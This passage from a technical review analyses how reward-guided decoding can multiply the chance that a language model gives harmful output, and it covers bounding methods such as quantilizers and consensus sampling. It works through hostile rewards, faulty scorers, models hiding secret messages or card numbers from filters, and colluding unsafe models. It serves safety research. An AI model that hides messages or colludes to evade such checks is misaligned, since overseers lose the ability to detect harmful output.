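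3. The decoder multiplies each token's probability by exp(V/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.
4. It draws a token, appends it and starts again.

Suppose the base model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and the scorer gives these openings values of 0.3 and 0.8. At β = 0.25, the probability of "Sure" rises to about 45%.

Mudgal and colleagues describe two ways to train the scorer. In the first, the base model writes complete responses and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from every prefix. In the second, the scorer learns to reduce the Bellman error, the gap between a prefix's value and the average value of its possible continuations.

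ARGS, another method from 2024, uses an ordinary reward model instead of a prefix scorer. The reward model is trained on finished responses, but ARGS applies it to unfinished ones. A candidate token's score is its log probability under the base model plus a weighted reward. GenARM, by Xu and colleagues, trains a second language model and uses its log probabilities as token rewards. Training makes the sum of these rewards higher for the answers people preferred. Unlike GenARM, ARGS has to run its reward model separately for each candidate token.

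In research from 2025 and 2026, Controlled Decoding and ARGS appear mostly as baselines. Newer methods compute scores more efficiently or use them more selectively. *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment* (Rashid, 2026) describes FaRMA, which scores all possible next tokens in one pass. On a summarisation task, FaRMA cut the average generation time from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. The method in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate scorer. It compares a model before and after preference training and picks the token whose probability the training raised by the largest factor. *LLMdoctor* (2026) trains a "doctor" model on token-level preferences and uses it to guide a frozen "patient" model.

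### Why exact scores keep the cap

Let W(prefix) be the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions of that prefix, weighted by their probability. The soft value is β · ln W. A decoder that uses exact soft values multiplies each next token's probability by W of the extended prefix, then divides by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add to 1. That sum is the average of W over the next token, which equals W of the current prefix, so the decoder in effect multiplies each token's probability by W(new prefix)/W(old prefix).

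Over a whole response of T tokens, the factors are

W(y₁)/Z · W(y₁y₂)/W(y₁) · … · exp(r(y)/β)/W(y₁…y_T₋₁) = exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

Every intermediate W appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. Z is the value of W before the first token. The result is the ideal reweighted distribution, with its cap of exp(S/β).

Controlled Decoding uses the average reward V instead of the soft value, so it samples from a different distribution. The cap still holds if V is exact. An average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average, so the divisor at each step is at least exp(V(old)/β). Each factor is therefore at most exp((V(new) − V(old))/β). Multiplying the factors cancels the intermediate values and leaves at most exp(S/β).

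The next example shows the effect of inexact scores. A harmful response consists of three particular tokens in a row, each with a base probability of 4.64%, so the response has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A hostile reward gives that response 1 and every other response 0. With β at 0.25, the cap is 54.6. The table compares three scorers.

| Scorer | Factor at token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product | Guided risk |
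|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact soft value | 1.11 | 3.13 | 15.7 | 54.3 | 0.54% |
| Exact average reward | 1.01 | 1.19 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 0.19% |
| 1 for any prefix that could still become the harmful response | 15.7 | 15.7 | 15.7 | 3,836 | 38% |

All three scorers give scores between 0 and 1 and use the same β. The exact scorers give a small boost early because most continuations of the first harmful token are harmless. The third scorer gives the full boost three times for a single reward.

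The third scorer could result from sound training. It correctly scores each prefix by the best reward still reachable from it, which would be sensible to learn if the only aim were a high reward. Rashid trains FaRMA so that prefixes that can lead to an optimal response score at least as high as any others, and this is also true of the third scorer.

### How small changes compound

If a decoder can raise the probability of each token by a factor of at most e^0.05, or about 1.05, it can raise the probability of a 200-token response by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. If a harmful response of that length has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and each token is equally likely given the ones before it, each has a probability of about 95.5%. The decoder can raise each to 100%, because that takes a factor of about 1.047, which is within the limit. The response is then certain. *Taming Imperfect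 Process Verifiers* notes more generally that a limit of 2 at each step can allow a factor of 2ᵀ over T steps.

The added risk depends on which tokens determine whether the response is harmful. Suppose the first token determines whether the model refuses, and complying always leads to harm. If the base model complies 1 time in 10,000, a 5% relative increase in that probability raises the risk to only 1.05 in 10,000, and later tokens can't raise it further. Compounding is worst when a response becomes harmful through many small choices, each of which looks ordinary.

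An approximately correct scorer can also loosen the cap. Suppose its estimate of W is always within 1% of the truth. The error can raise the numerator of each factor by 1% and lower the divisor by 1%, so over 200 tokens the product can exceed the exact one by a factor of up to 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. At β = 0.25, a 1% error in W is an error of only 0.0025 in the soft value. With a 5% error in W, the product could be too large by a factor of about 300 million.

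These are worst cases, in which every error favours the same response. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives a milder example. The base model writes random strings of a, b and c, and the reward rules out c. An exact decoder would use a and b equally often, but the scorer overrates any prefix ending in a by a small fraction ε. The total variation distance between the decoder's output and the ideal distribution grows at least in proportion to ε times the square root of the length, until it levels off. When ε is 10%, the distance is about 0.26 at 200 letters and 0.55 at 1,000.

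Some errors weaken guidance instead. In another of the paper's examples, the scorer lags by one token, so it gives every candidate for the next token the same score. The decoder's output then matches the base model's.

Errors don't build up with length if the scorer is consistent, meaning it is the exact value function for some reward, even the wrong one. The decoder then applies exponential reweighting with that reward, and the cap depends on that reward's range. But training a scorer to predict rewards separately at each prefix doesn't ensure that it is consistent.

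GenARM has a related problem. Xu and colleagues start from a formula for whole responses with one normalising constant, but their decoder normalises at every token. The two methods give the same distribution only if the product of the token normalisers is the same for every response. Token-level normalisation can reproduce the ideal distribution with a suitable reward model, but training compares only the totals for whole responses. The decoder can also change a token's probability greatly in one step. With β = 1 and two possible tokens, if the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 1% and the reward model gives it 99%, the decoder gives it 50%.

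The same reasoning explains why realigning a trained model token by token is exact at λ = 1, where every normaliser is 1, but only approximate at other values of λ.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proposes a decoder that can backtrack. At each step it may add a token, delete the last one or do nothing, with probabilities that depend on the scores. If the final reward is exact and every intermediate score is within a fixed factor of its true value, the distribution of finished responses approaches the ideal one, whatever their length. This restores the cap, apart from a small error that shrinks quickly with more steps. The computation for one finished response grows roughly with the cube of its length, or the square in an improved version. If the scores are accurate only on average, the guarantee is weaker. It keeps typical responses from the ideal distribution from becoming too rare,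 but it doesn't limit how likely harmful ones are.

### Choosing the best of several blocks

Mudgal and colleagues also apply best-of-n in stages. The decoder draws several continuations of, say, 32 tokens, keeps the one with the highest prefix score and repeats from there. The limit grows by a factor of n with every block, so four candidates per block allow a factor of 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, over 16 blocks. Best-of-4 on complete responses generates the same amount of text, but its limit is 4.

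Suppose a response is harmful only if each of its 16 blocks is of a particular type, which the base model generates 56% of the time. The base risk is then 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the prefix scorer always gives the highest score to that type, best-of-4 selects it about 96% of the time in each block, and the guided risk is 55%. Best-of-4 on whole responses would raise the risk to at most 0.04%. Even if the base risk were one in a billion, spread evenly over the blocks, the blockwise decoder would give a harmful response about 0.5% of the time.

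This compounding also makes the method efficient. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, six candidates per block achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50 on whole responses. But for a response of four blocks, the maximum multiplier would be 6⁴, or 1,296, instead of 50.

KL divergence adds up across steps in the same way that probability ratios multiply. By the chain rule, the divergence for a whole response is

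KL(g ‖ b) = Σ E[ KL(next token under g ‖ next token under b) ],

where the sum runs over token positions and E averages over the prefixes that the guided decoder writes. An average of 0.05 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 200 tokens. For blocks, Mudgal and colleagues multiply the best-of-n bound by the number of blocks. Best-of-4 has a bound of 0.64 nats per block, or 10.2 nats over 16 blocks, which is more than the 9.2 nats needed to make a 1-in-10,000 response certain. To keep a 200-token response within the 3.17 nats of best-of-64, a decoder could spend only about 0.016 nats per token.

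### Choosing only among the base model's top tokens

Many decoders use the reward to choose only among the k tokens that the base model ranks highest, mainly to save computation. *CARE* (2025) tested a version of ARGS in which a guard model that detects harmful text scored ten candidates at each step, a number chosen for efficiency. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) also used ten in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

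The restriction rules out very unlikely tokens where the base model has many plausible options, but it offers less protection where the model strongly favors one token. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 99%, the tenth-ranked token might have 0.05% and still be allowed. A reward with a large enough range could increase that token's probability about 2,000-fold in one step, making it nearly certain.

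Even with a very small k, a top-k limit doesn't restrict how improbable the whole response can be under the base model. Ten tokens in a row, each ranked second with a probability of 30%, have a combined probability of about 6 in a million. Reward guidance with a top-2 limit could still select all ten, making that sequence about 170,000 times as likely as under the base model. Limiting the whole response requires tracking the cumulative ratio of guided to base probability across its tokens.

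Berdoz and colleagues use a probability threshold instead of a rank. Their decoder considers only tokens whose probability under the preference-trained model is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. They added this rule because choosing the highest-scoring token without it typically produced degenerate text. The rule protects a confident refusal better than a rank cutoff does, since a threshold of one tenth would remove the 0.05% token in the earlier example. But it would allow every token in the ten-token sequence, because each has a probability of 30% and a tenth of the top token's probability can't exceed 10%.

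### Steering only some tokens

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, apply guidance only where the base model is uncertain. Their decoder uses the value model only when the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when several tokens are plausible, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it samples from the base model. Across the models and tasks they tested, results were usually best when the decoder steered between 20% and 80% of tokens.

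The ratio of guided to base probability is 1 at unsteered positions, so only steered tokens affect the product. The table shows the largest possible product for a 200-token response under two limits on each steered token.

| Tokens steered | Limit of e^0.05 per token | Limit of e^0.25 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (20%) | 7.4 | 22,000 |
| 100 (50%) | 148 | 72 billion |
| 160 (80%) | 2,981 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
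| 200 (100%) | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Steering a fifth of the tokens at the weaker setting cuts the limit from 22,000 to 7.4, but making the guidance five times as strong raises it back to 22,000. Hu and colleagues present stronger guidance as one of the benefits of sparse steering, so developers may well combine the two. At their default value-model weight of 1, a one-point lead in score multiplies one token's odds over another by about 2.7.

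It matters which positions are guided, as well as how many. Tokens have the most room to gain probability where the base model is uncertain, since a token with a base probability of 99% can rise by only about 1%. But guiding only uncertain positions protects confident refusals. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 99%, the entropy is around 0.1, far below the threshold of about 1.0 that worked best in the experiments, so even an adversarial reward could not affect that token. The protection is weaker when the model is less certain about refusing. Hu and colleagues found that harmful prompts produced higher entropy than other prompts, so their decoder intervened more often on them. They also warn that some low-entropy tokens can have large effects on what follows.

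### How well scorers judge unfinished responses

Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model trained only to compare finished responses can give any score to an unfinished one. For example, it could give zero to every unfinished response and the right score to every finished one. It would fit its training data perfectly, but a token-by-token decoder using it would match the base model until the last token, so any penalty for harm would come too late to prevent it.

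Rashid reports a test in which two people compared pairs of summaries, some of them cut short, and picked the more promising one in each pair. A reward model trained on full responses agreed with them 80% of the time on complete summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% on summaries cut to 25%, 50% and 75% of their length. The test used only 40 pairs, so these figures are rough, but the model did no better than chance on the shortened summaries.

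Training the reward model on unfinished responses helps. On a summarisation task, Rashid and colleagues' version earned an average reward of 2.36, against 1.57 for ARGS, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to those of ARGS 73% of the time. However, they assume that every prefix of a preferred response is better than the matching prefix of a rejected one. They also prove that their token rule is a ratio of two different reweighted distributions, for sequences of successive lengths, so it doesn't reproduce the ideal distribution for whole responses.

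Even on finished responses, Mudgal and colleagues' prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model used to train them. On test data, they picked the response people preferred about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

Hu and colleagues found another weakness in scorers trained to predict the same final reward from every prefix. The scores barely changed after the first few tokens. When they inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple" at the start of a response, one such scorer rated it 5.2 standard deviations below the surrounding text. When they inserted it halfway through, the gap was only 1.3. They then trained the scorer so that only the average of a response's token scores had to match its reward, and the gap at the halfway point grew to 4.8. The new scores are more useful for steering, but matching an average does not make them consistent, so they still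 don't guarantee the whole-response cap.

### Measured effects on harmful output

Hu and colleagues tested guidance at every token on 100 harmful requests, using pretrained models without safety training. A separate reward model scored the answers.

| Model and type of request | No guidance | ARGS | Hu and colleagues' value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | 16.25 |
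| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary requests | 1.81 | −9.57 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −3.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary requests | −17.96 | −18.05 | −8.52 |

ARGS slightly improved the answers to harmful requests but made Qwen's ordinary answers much worse. The better-trained value model improved both kinds of answer. These results are average reward scores, so they don't show what share of responses were harmful, and they could miss rare failures. The reward in these tests also favoured safe answers, so the results are a poor guide to what an arbitrary reward could do.

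Results on models that already have safety training are less encouraging. Wang and colleagues got no meaningful improvement from Controlled Decoding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reward rose by only 0.06 at the best setting, and stronger guidance quickly made the output worse. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) points out that methods such as ARGS were originally designed to maximise reward without considering safety. Mudgal and colleagues reported inconsistent effects on safety and advised "extreme caution" in using such techniques for that purpose.

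Einbinder and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that guidance can reduce safety. On prompts that the base model already answered safely, they found that ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS (which resamples segments of text) made the answers less safe and less helpful. The researchers attribute this to how often the three methods intervene. Their own value-filtered decoder limits how often it changes a safe answer.

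## Decoders built to enforce a limit on added risk

The limits described so far are by-products of how each decoder works. A developer can also fix the risk multiplier K first, then look for the decoder that achieves the most reward within that limit.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor solved this problem for AI agents in general in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how useful they look, then picks at random from the top share of a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. For a language model, the trusted distribution is the base model, and the decoder ranks responses by reward. It keeps the highest-scoring responses that together make up 1/K of the base model's probability, makes each of them K times as likely, and never gives any of the others. With K = 64, it samples from the top 1.6%.

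MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, states that if an agent picks from the top 10% of actions, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution. Unlike the earlier limit on average harm, this limit doesn't require extreme costs to be rare, but it does require that no cost be negative.

No other decoder with the same cap earns more reward. Let g\* be the quantilizer's distribution, t the reward at its cut-off, and g any other distribution with g(y) ≤ K · b(y) for every response. Then

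Σ (g\*(y) − g(y)) · (r(y) − t) ≥ 0,

because no term in the sum is negative. Above the cut-off, g\*(y) equals K · b(y), the most that the cap allows, so both factors are at least zero. Below the cut-off, g\*(y) is zero, so neither factor is positive. Both distributions sum to 1, which makes the terms containing t cancel, and what remains says that g\* has at least as high an average reward as g.

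Finding the exact cut-off would require knowing how the reward ranks everything the base model might write. The decoder can approximate it by drawing N responses from the base model and picking one at random from the m with the highest reward. It chooses any particular draw with probability at most 1/m, and there are N draws, so g(S) ≤ (N/m) · b(S) for every set S. This cap of N/m holds exactly, even when the estimate of the cut-off is rough. The table compares decoders with a cap of 64, assuming no ties in the reward.

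| Decoder | Draws | Average reward percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 98.5 |
| Random choice from the best 2 of 128 | 128 | 98.8 |
| Random choice from the best 10 of 640 | 640 | 99.1 |
| Exact quantilizer | – | 99.2 |

Best-of-64 is already close to the optimum, and a tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 0.7 of a percentile point. A near-equivalent of the quantilizer is in ordinary use for language models, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The rewind-and-repeat method that Beirami and colleagues study is an exact quantilizer if its threshold is set at the cut-off. Exponential reweighting does much worse by this standard. If the reward is the percentile itself and β is set to guarantee a cap of 64 for any reward with the same range, the average percentile is 77.5. The largest ratio it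 reaches with that reward is only about 4.2, so it leaves most of the permitted increase unused.

The restriction to non-negative costs matters because a quantilizer's guarantee weakens when the reward can miss benefits as well as harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the reward and whatever the reward misses. If the reward can miss only harms, a quantilizer offers the best worst-case guarantee available. Suppose instead that it misses a benefit worth 1 in half of the base model's responses and a harm worth 1 in the other half. These average to zero in the base model, but a quantilizer could return only the harmful half, and its loss would then exceed any multiple of the base model's average. In general, if the reward can miss benefits of up to c per response, the guaranteed performance falls by a further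 (K − 1) · c. A limit on the probability of harm avoids this problem because good responses can't offset bad ones in that probability.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximise the flawed rewards exploited them in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of demonstrations did clearly better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including the pinball game, the only task where the guarantee applied. These quantilizers were neural networks trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations, so they could generalise in ways that break the cap, a risk that does not arise when a decoder chooses among the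 base model's own samples.

### A running budget for token-by-token guidance

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Generating text is such a game, with one move per token, and a separate cap on each token would compound as it does for other token-level methods. The decoder needs a single cap for the whole response, which it can enforce by keeping a running ratio. After t tokens, this is

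wₜ = g(y₁)/b(y₁) · g(y₂ | y₁)/b(y₂ | y₁) · … · g(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)/b(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁).

When choosing the next token, the decoder may multiply any candidate's base-model probability by at most K/wₜ, so the running ratio wₜ never exceeds K. For a finished response, this ratio equals g(y)/b(y), so the guided risk q is at most Kp, however bad the scorer is. If the ratio reaches K, the permitted factor is 1 and no token can gain probability. Since the probabilities must sum to 1, none can lose probability either, and the decoder samples from the unchanged base model for the rest of the response.

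One way to keep within the permitted factor is to mix the guided and base probabilities for the next token. If guidance alone would raise some token's probability by a factor of up to F, where F is greater than 1, the decoder gives guidance a weight of

λ = min(1, (K/wₜ − 1)/(F − 1))

and gives the base model the remaining 1 − λ.

In the earlier example, a faulty scorer boosted each of three harmful tokens by a factor of 15.7 and raised the risk from 0.01% to 38%. With a budget of K = 64, the decoder can still boost the first token by 15.7, but it can boost the second by only about 4.1, because 15.7 × 4.1 is about 64. That uses up the budget, so the third token gets no boost and the guided risk is 0.64%.

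The budget can also recover, because the running ratio falls whenever the decoder draws a token that guidance made less likely. But the ratio's logarithm still rises on average, by the KL divergence per token. Guidance that averages 0.05 nats per token would use up a budget of ln 64, or 4.16 nats, after about 83 tokens, and the base model would write most of a 200-token response alone. A reward for a cheerful tone might use up the whole budget in the opening sentences.

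With a perfect scorer, the decoder would never use up its budget early. If the scorer gave the exact probability C, for every prefix, that the base model's continuation would end up among the top 1/K of responses, the decoder could reproduce the quantilizer token by token. Its running ratio would be K · C, which reaches K only once a top response is certain. With an inaccurate scorer, the decoder uses up budget on prefixes that only look promising. The budget still limits the harm from these errors, but less guidance is possible later in the response.

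Decoders that always take the highest-scoring token can't satisfy such a budget in practice. They give a single response with probability 1, so the base model would have to give that response at least 1 time in 64, and base models rarely repeat anything longer than a few words that often. Similarly, Carey argues that an algorithm that picks the one action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behaviour can lose an unlimited amount when there are very many possible actions.

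### Near access-freeness

Near access-freeness, the copyright condition of Vyas and colleagues, is a K-fold limit with a different reference model. For each copyrighted work, the reference is a safe model trained without access to that work, and no response may be more than K times as likely as it is under that model. Their "event bound" applies the earlier inequality q ≤ Kp to the set of responses that closely resemble the work, with the safe model in place of the base model. They state the limit in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of K, so a multiplier of 64 is 6 bits.

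Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical. Instead, the method splits the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and trains a model on each half. At least one of the two models is then trained without any given work. The decoder gives each response a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Those smaller values sum to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the models. Rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies each by 1/(1 − TV), and this factor caps how much more likely a response can be under the decoder than under either model.

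In one example, two models each recite a different memorised work half the time and otherwise agree. The combined decoder never recites either work, because the model that didn't see it assigns it zero probability. The total variation distance between the models is 0.5, so no other response becomes more than twice as likely.

The redrawing decoder mentioned earlier can filter the output of any existing system. It rejects a draft if the ratio of the draft's probability under that system to its probability under the safe model is too high. A smoother version keeps some drafts that exceed the limit, with a probability that falls as the ratio rises. A developer could apply either filter to a token-guided decoder, with the base model as the safe model, because both probabilities in the ratio are products of token probabilities the decoder has already computed. Either filter would be harder to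 use with best-of-n, where the exact guided probability of a response depends on its rank among everything the base model might write.

The researchers tried the filter on an image generator whose training data contained many copies of two pictures. It rejected 3.5% of the generated images, and none of the 2,000 sampled afterwards was a copy. The threshold was 500 bits, which permits an image to be 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely as under a safe model. That can still be a meaningful limit for one exact picture, whose probability under a safe model they estimate at around 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, but it would not constrain a category of harm with a base risk of 1 in 10,000.

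The same difficulty arises with text. When two small language models were trained on separate data and combined token by token, the bound on the maximum ratio averaged 0.228 bits per token. Over 200 tokens, that would come to about 46 bits, or a factor of 5 × 10¹³. The paper argues that copying remains unlikely because the probability of any particular text shrinks faster, by about 3.2 bits per token. But harmful answers can be worded in many ways, so their total probability need not shrink as responses get longer.

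### How consensus sampling works

Kalai and colleagues extend the smaller-of-two idea to any number of models, some of which may be under an adversary's control. The developer chooses s, the number of models that the guarantee should rely on, and R, the maximum number of rounds. For a response y, let all(y) be the average of the probabilities that all the models give it, and low(y) the average of the s smallest. Each round has three steps:

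1. Choose one of the models at random and draw a response y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under every model.
3. Return y with probability low(y)/all(y). Otherwise, start the next round.

If the decoder accepts no response in R rounds, it abstains. When only one model assigns a high probability to a response y, low(y) is small and all(y) is much larger, so the decoder nearly always rejects y.

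The abstention rate follows from a single round. The decoder draws y with probability all(y) and accepts it with probability low(y)/all(y), so it returns y in that round with probability low(y). Let Z be the sum of low(y) over all responses. Each round then returns something with probability Z, and

P(abstain) = (1 − Z)ᴿ.

For the risk, take any unsafe set U. Over R rounds, the probability of returning a response in U is at most R times the sum of low(y) over U. Now pick any s of the models. For each response, the average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average of the probabilities from the chosen models. Summing over U shows that low(y) adds up to no more than those models' average risk. This is true of every choice of s models, including the safest, so

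guided risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safest models).

Nobody has to know which models are safest, and they may be different models for different kinds of harm.

The probability of returning a response in U is exactly (1 − (1 − Z)ᴿ)/Z times the sum of low(y) over U. This multiplier grows with R but never exceeds 1/Z, even with unlimited rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove that no decoder that always answers can guarantee a multiplier below 1/Z, and that no decoder can improve on both the worst-case multiplier and the abstention rate of their method.

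### The base model and its guided version

When the two models are the base and its guided version and s = 1, low(y) is the smaller of their two probabilities for y, and Z is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between them. If TV is 0.9, Z is 0.1. With R = 20, the decoder then abstains 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the time, and the risk is at most 20p. The exact formula tightens this limit to 8.8p. The same limit applies relative to the guided version's risk, so if guidance has made the model safer than the base, the limit is lower.

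Consensus sampling keeps much of the reward. Best-of-64 has a total variation distance of about 0.92 from the base model. If a developer could compute best-of-64's probabilities exactly, consensus sampling with unlimited rounds would lower the average reward percentile from 98.5 to 95.9 and the multiplier from 64 to 12.7. A quantilizer with the same multiplier averages 96.1, so consensus sampling is nearly as good here, and it can work with a guided decoder that someone else has built.

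Kalai and colleagues also show that, with s = 1 and a trusted base model, the output is the same as if the decoder had drawn R responses from the base model and let an adversary who controls the guided model pick one or none. This adversary has no more power than one who controls the reward in best-of-R, except that it can also choose to return no response. Because it has only R + 1 options, it can hide at most about 4.4 bits of information in an answer when R = 20.

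A hostile reward can make the decoder abstain on almost every request. Suppose the reward makes the guided version always give one particular harmful response, which the base model gives 1 time in 10,000. The overlap Z is then 1 in 10,000. Over 20 rounds, the decoder abstains on 99.8% of requests and gives the harmful response to the other 0.2%. The limit of 20p holds, but the service is useless. The limit also covers only one call, so the risk accumulates if a user keeps asking.

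### Experiments and the overlap between models

Kalai and colleagues ran two small experiments. In one, three sources generated strings of 64 random bits, and one source hid a secret message in positions known only to the attacker. Consensus sampling suppressed longer messages more strongly, because the other two sources rarely produced them by chance.

The other experiment used images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two sources generated ordinary pictures, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in pictures that looked normal. Choosing a source at random would leak the number a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling did not return a picture with a hidden number on any of the 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of them with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Because there were only 30 prompts, a true leak rate of up to about 12% would be consistent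 with these results.

The set-up was favourable because the two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Separately trained models may hardly overlap, even if both are safe. For example, two models might differ only in style, with one taking the first option in each choice of wording 60% of the time and the other 40%. If the choices are independent, the overlap between the models is about 4% after 100 choices and 0.4% after 200. With s = 1, the decoder would need an average of about 230 rounds to return a response with 200 choices.

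Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do somewhat better than this, since a model that has started with one punctuation style tends to keep to it. They still call small overlap a crucial limitation. They suggest, among other things, training models towards a shared standard distribution and using the method for short, constrained answers such as yes or no. A base model and its guided version can suit the method better. Under best-of-64, they overlap by at least 8% however long the response is, because guidance only selects among complete base-model responses. Under token-by-token guidance, small differences accumulate, so the overlap can shrink as the response gets longer.

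Using more models in consensus sampling helps only if they fail independently. An attacker would have to plant the same hidden trigger in more than a few models to defeat the method. But the same jailbreak often works on many models, and consensus sampling offers little protection if all the models comply.

### Avoiding abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds but stores the rejected candidates. If every round fails, a "trace phase" takes the candidates that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each one, it ignores the s models that give that candidate the lowest probability and adds up the probabilities from the rest. It returns the candidate with the highest total.

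Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the safe models, plus (1 − Z)ᴿ · ρ, where ρ is the probability that the trace phase returns something harmful. To treat the extra term as negligible, the paper assumes that more than half of the models are safe, Z is above zero, and R is large. These assumptions are hard to meet when overlap is small. For example, with Z = 0.04 and R = 20, the trace phase decides 44% of requests, and reducing that to 1 in 10,000 would take 226 rounds. The paper's main bound, which uses the number of models instead of R as the multiplier, also requires at least as many models as rounds.

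The paper tested the method in simulation, using output probabilities from three Qwen models for the safe models and altered versions of them for the unsafe ones. Its "safe rate" is the share of all runs that end with an answer from a safe model, so abstaining lowers it. The share of runs that end with an answer from an unsafe model is 100% minus the safe and abstention rates.

| Setting and method | Answer from a safe model | Abstained | Answer from an unsafe model |
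|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority, consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Safe majority, reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding unsafe models, consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding unsafe models, reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The paper reports a fivefold gain in safety, but the reliable version returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models. It is much more useful than a decoder that abstains on most requests, but less safe if abstaining counts as safe. None of these figures measures harm directly, because an answer from an unsafe model is not necessarily harmful.

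The guarantee doesn't cover a base model paired with its guided version, because one trusted model out of two is not a majority. But a developer who already trusts the base model can avoid abstentions more simply, by having the decoder return a fresh answer from the base model after R failed rounds. This adds at most p to the risk, bringing the total to at most (R + 1) · p. With a total variation distance of 0.9 and 20 rounds, the sharper limit rises only from 8.8p to 8.9p. With a hostile reward that would otherwise make the decoder abstain, users get the base model's ordinary answers nearly all the time.

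## How safe the base model itself is

A risk multiplier K limits the guided risk to K times the base risk p. The argument from closeness therefore depends as much on its first premise, that p is small, as on the design of the decoder. Developers have to estimate p from samples, and rarer harm takes more samples to measure.

### What clean samples prove

Suppose a tester draws m responses from the base model and finds no harmful ones. With a base risk of p, a clean test has probability (1 − p)ᵐ. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p that makes this probability smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05 gives p of about ln(20)/m, and ln(20) is very close to 3, so

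p ≤ 3/m.

The table multiplies this limit by K to get a limit on the guided risk for best-of-4 and best-of-64.

| Clean samples | Limit on p | Best-of-4 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.012% | 0.19% |
| 1.92 million | 0.00016% | 0.0006% | 0.01% |

Ten thousand clean samples from the base model guarantee only that best-of-64 returns a harmful response at most 1.9% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes about 1.9 million clean samples. A single harmful response among the 10,000 raises the limit for best-of-64 to 3%, because the limit on p, the base model's rate of harmful responses, rises to about 4.7/m, where m is the number of samples. If the judge misses half of all harmful responses, a clean test shows only that p is at most 6/m.

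Many safety tests draw one response per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this misses by testing five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks. When Olmo-3-7B answered each request once, always taking the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to one request (0.3%). When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

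The higher figures also mean that best-of-10,000 would have returned a harmful answer to 74% of these requests if the reward had ranked harmful answers first.

### Estimating risks too small to sample

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They first make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which they compute from the difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples. They sample from this steered model and correct for the steering:

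estimate of p = average of u(y) · b(y)/s(y),

where u(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, b(y) is the original model's probability of the response and s(y) is the steered model's. If half of the steered model's responses are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely as under the original model, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method estimated risks of about that size from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing. It needs access to the model's weights.

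The importance-sampling estimate is right on average, but with a limited sample it will usually be too low if the steered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the base model does produce. This error can't be detected from the samples themselves. An estimate of zero therefore lacks the 3/m guarantee that harm-free samples from the base model provide.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how well such samplers reproduce a model's rare behaviour. They drew 50 million short responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and chose 21 test cases, such as swearing or switching into Chinese, with probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100,000. No method they tested reproduced the behaviour accurately with little computation. Steering and specially written prompts improved little beyond about 100,000 runs of the model. Fine-tuning on genuine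 examples caught up after about a million runs, but it requires first finding those examples by ordinary sampling, the computation these methods are meant to avoid.

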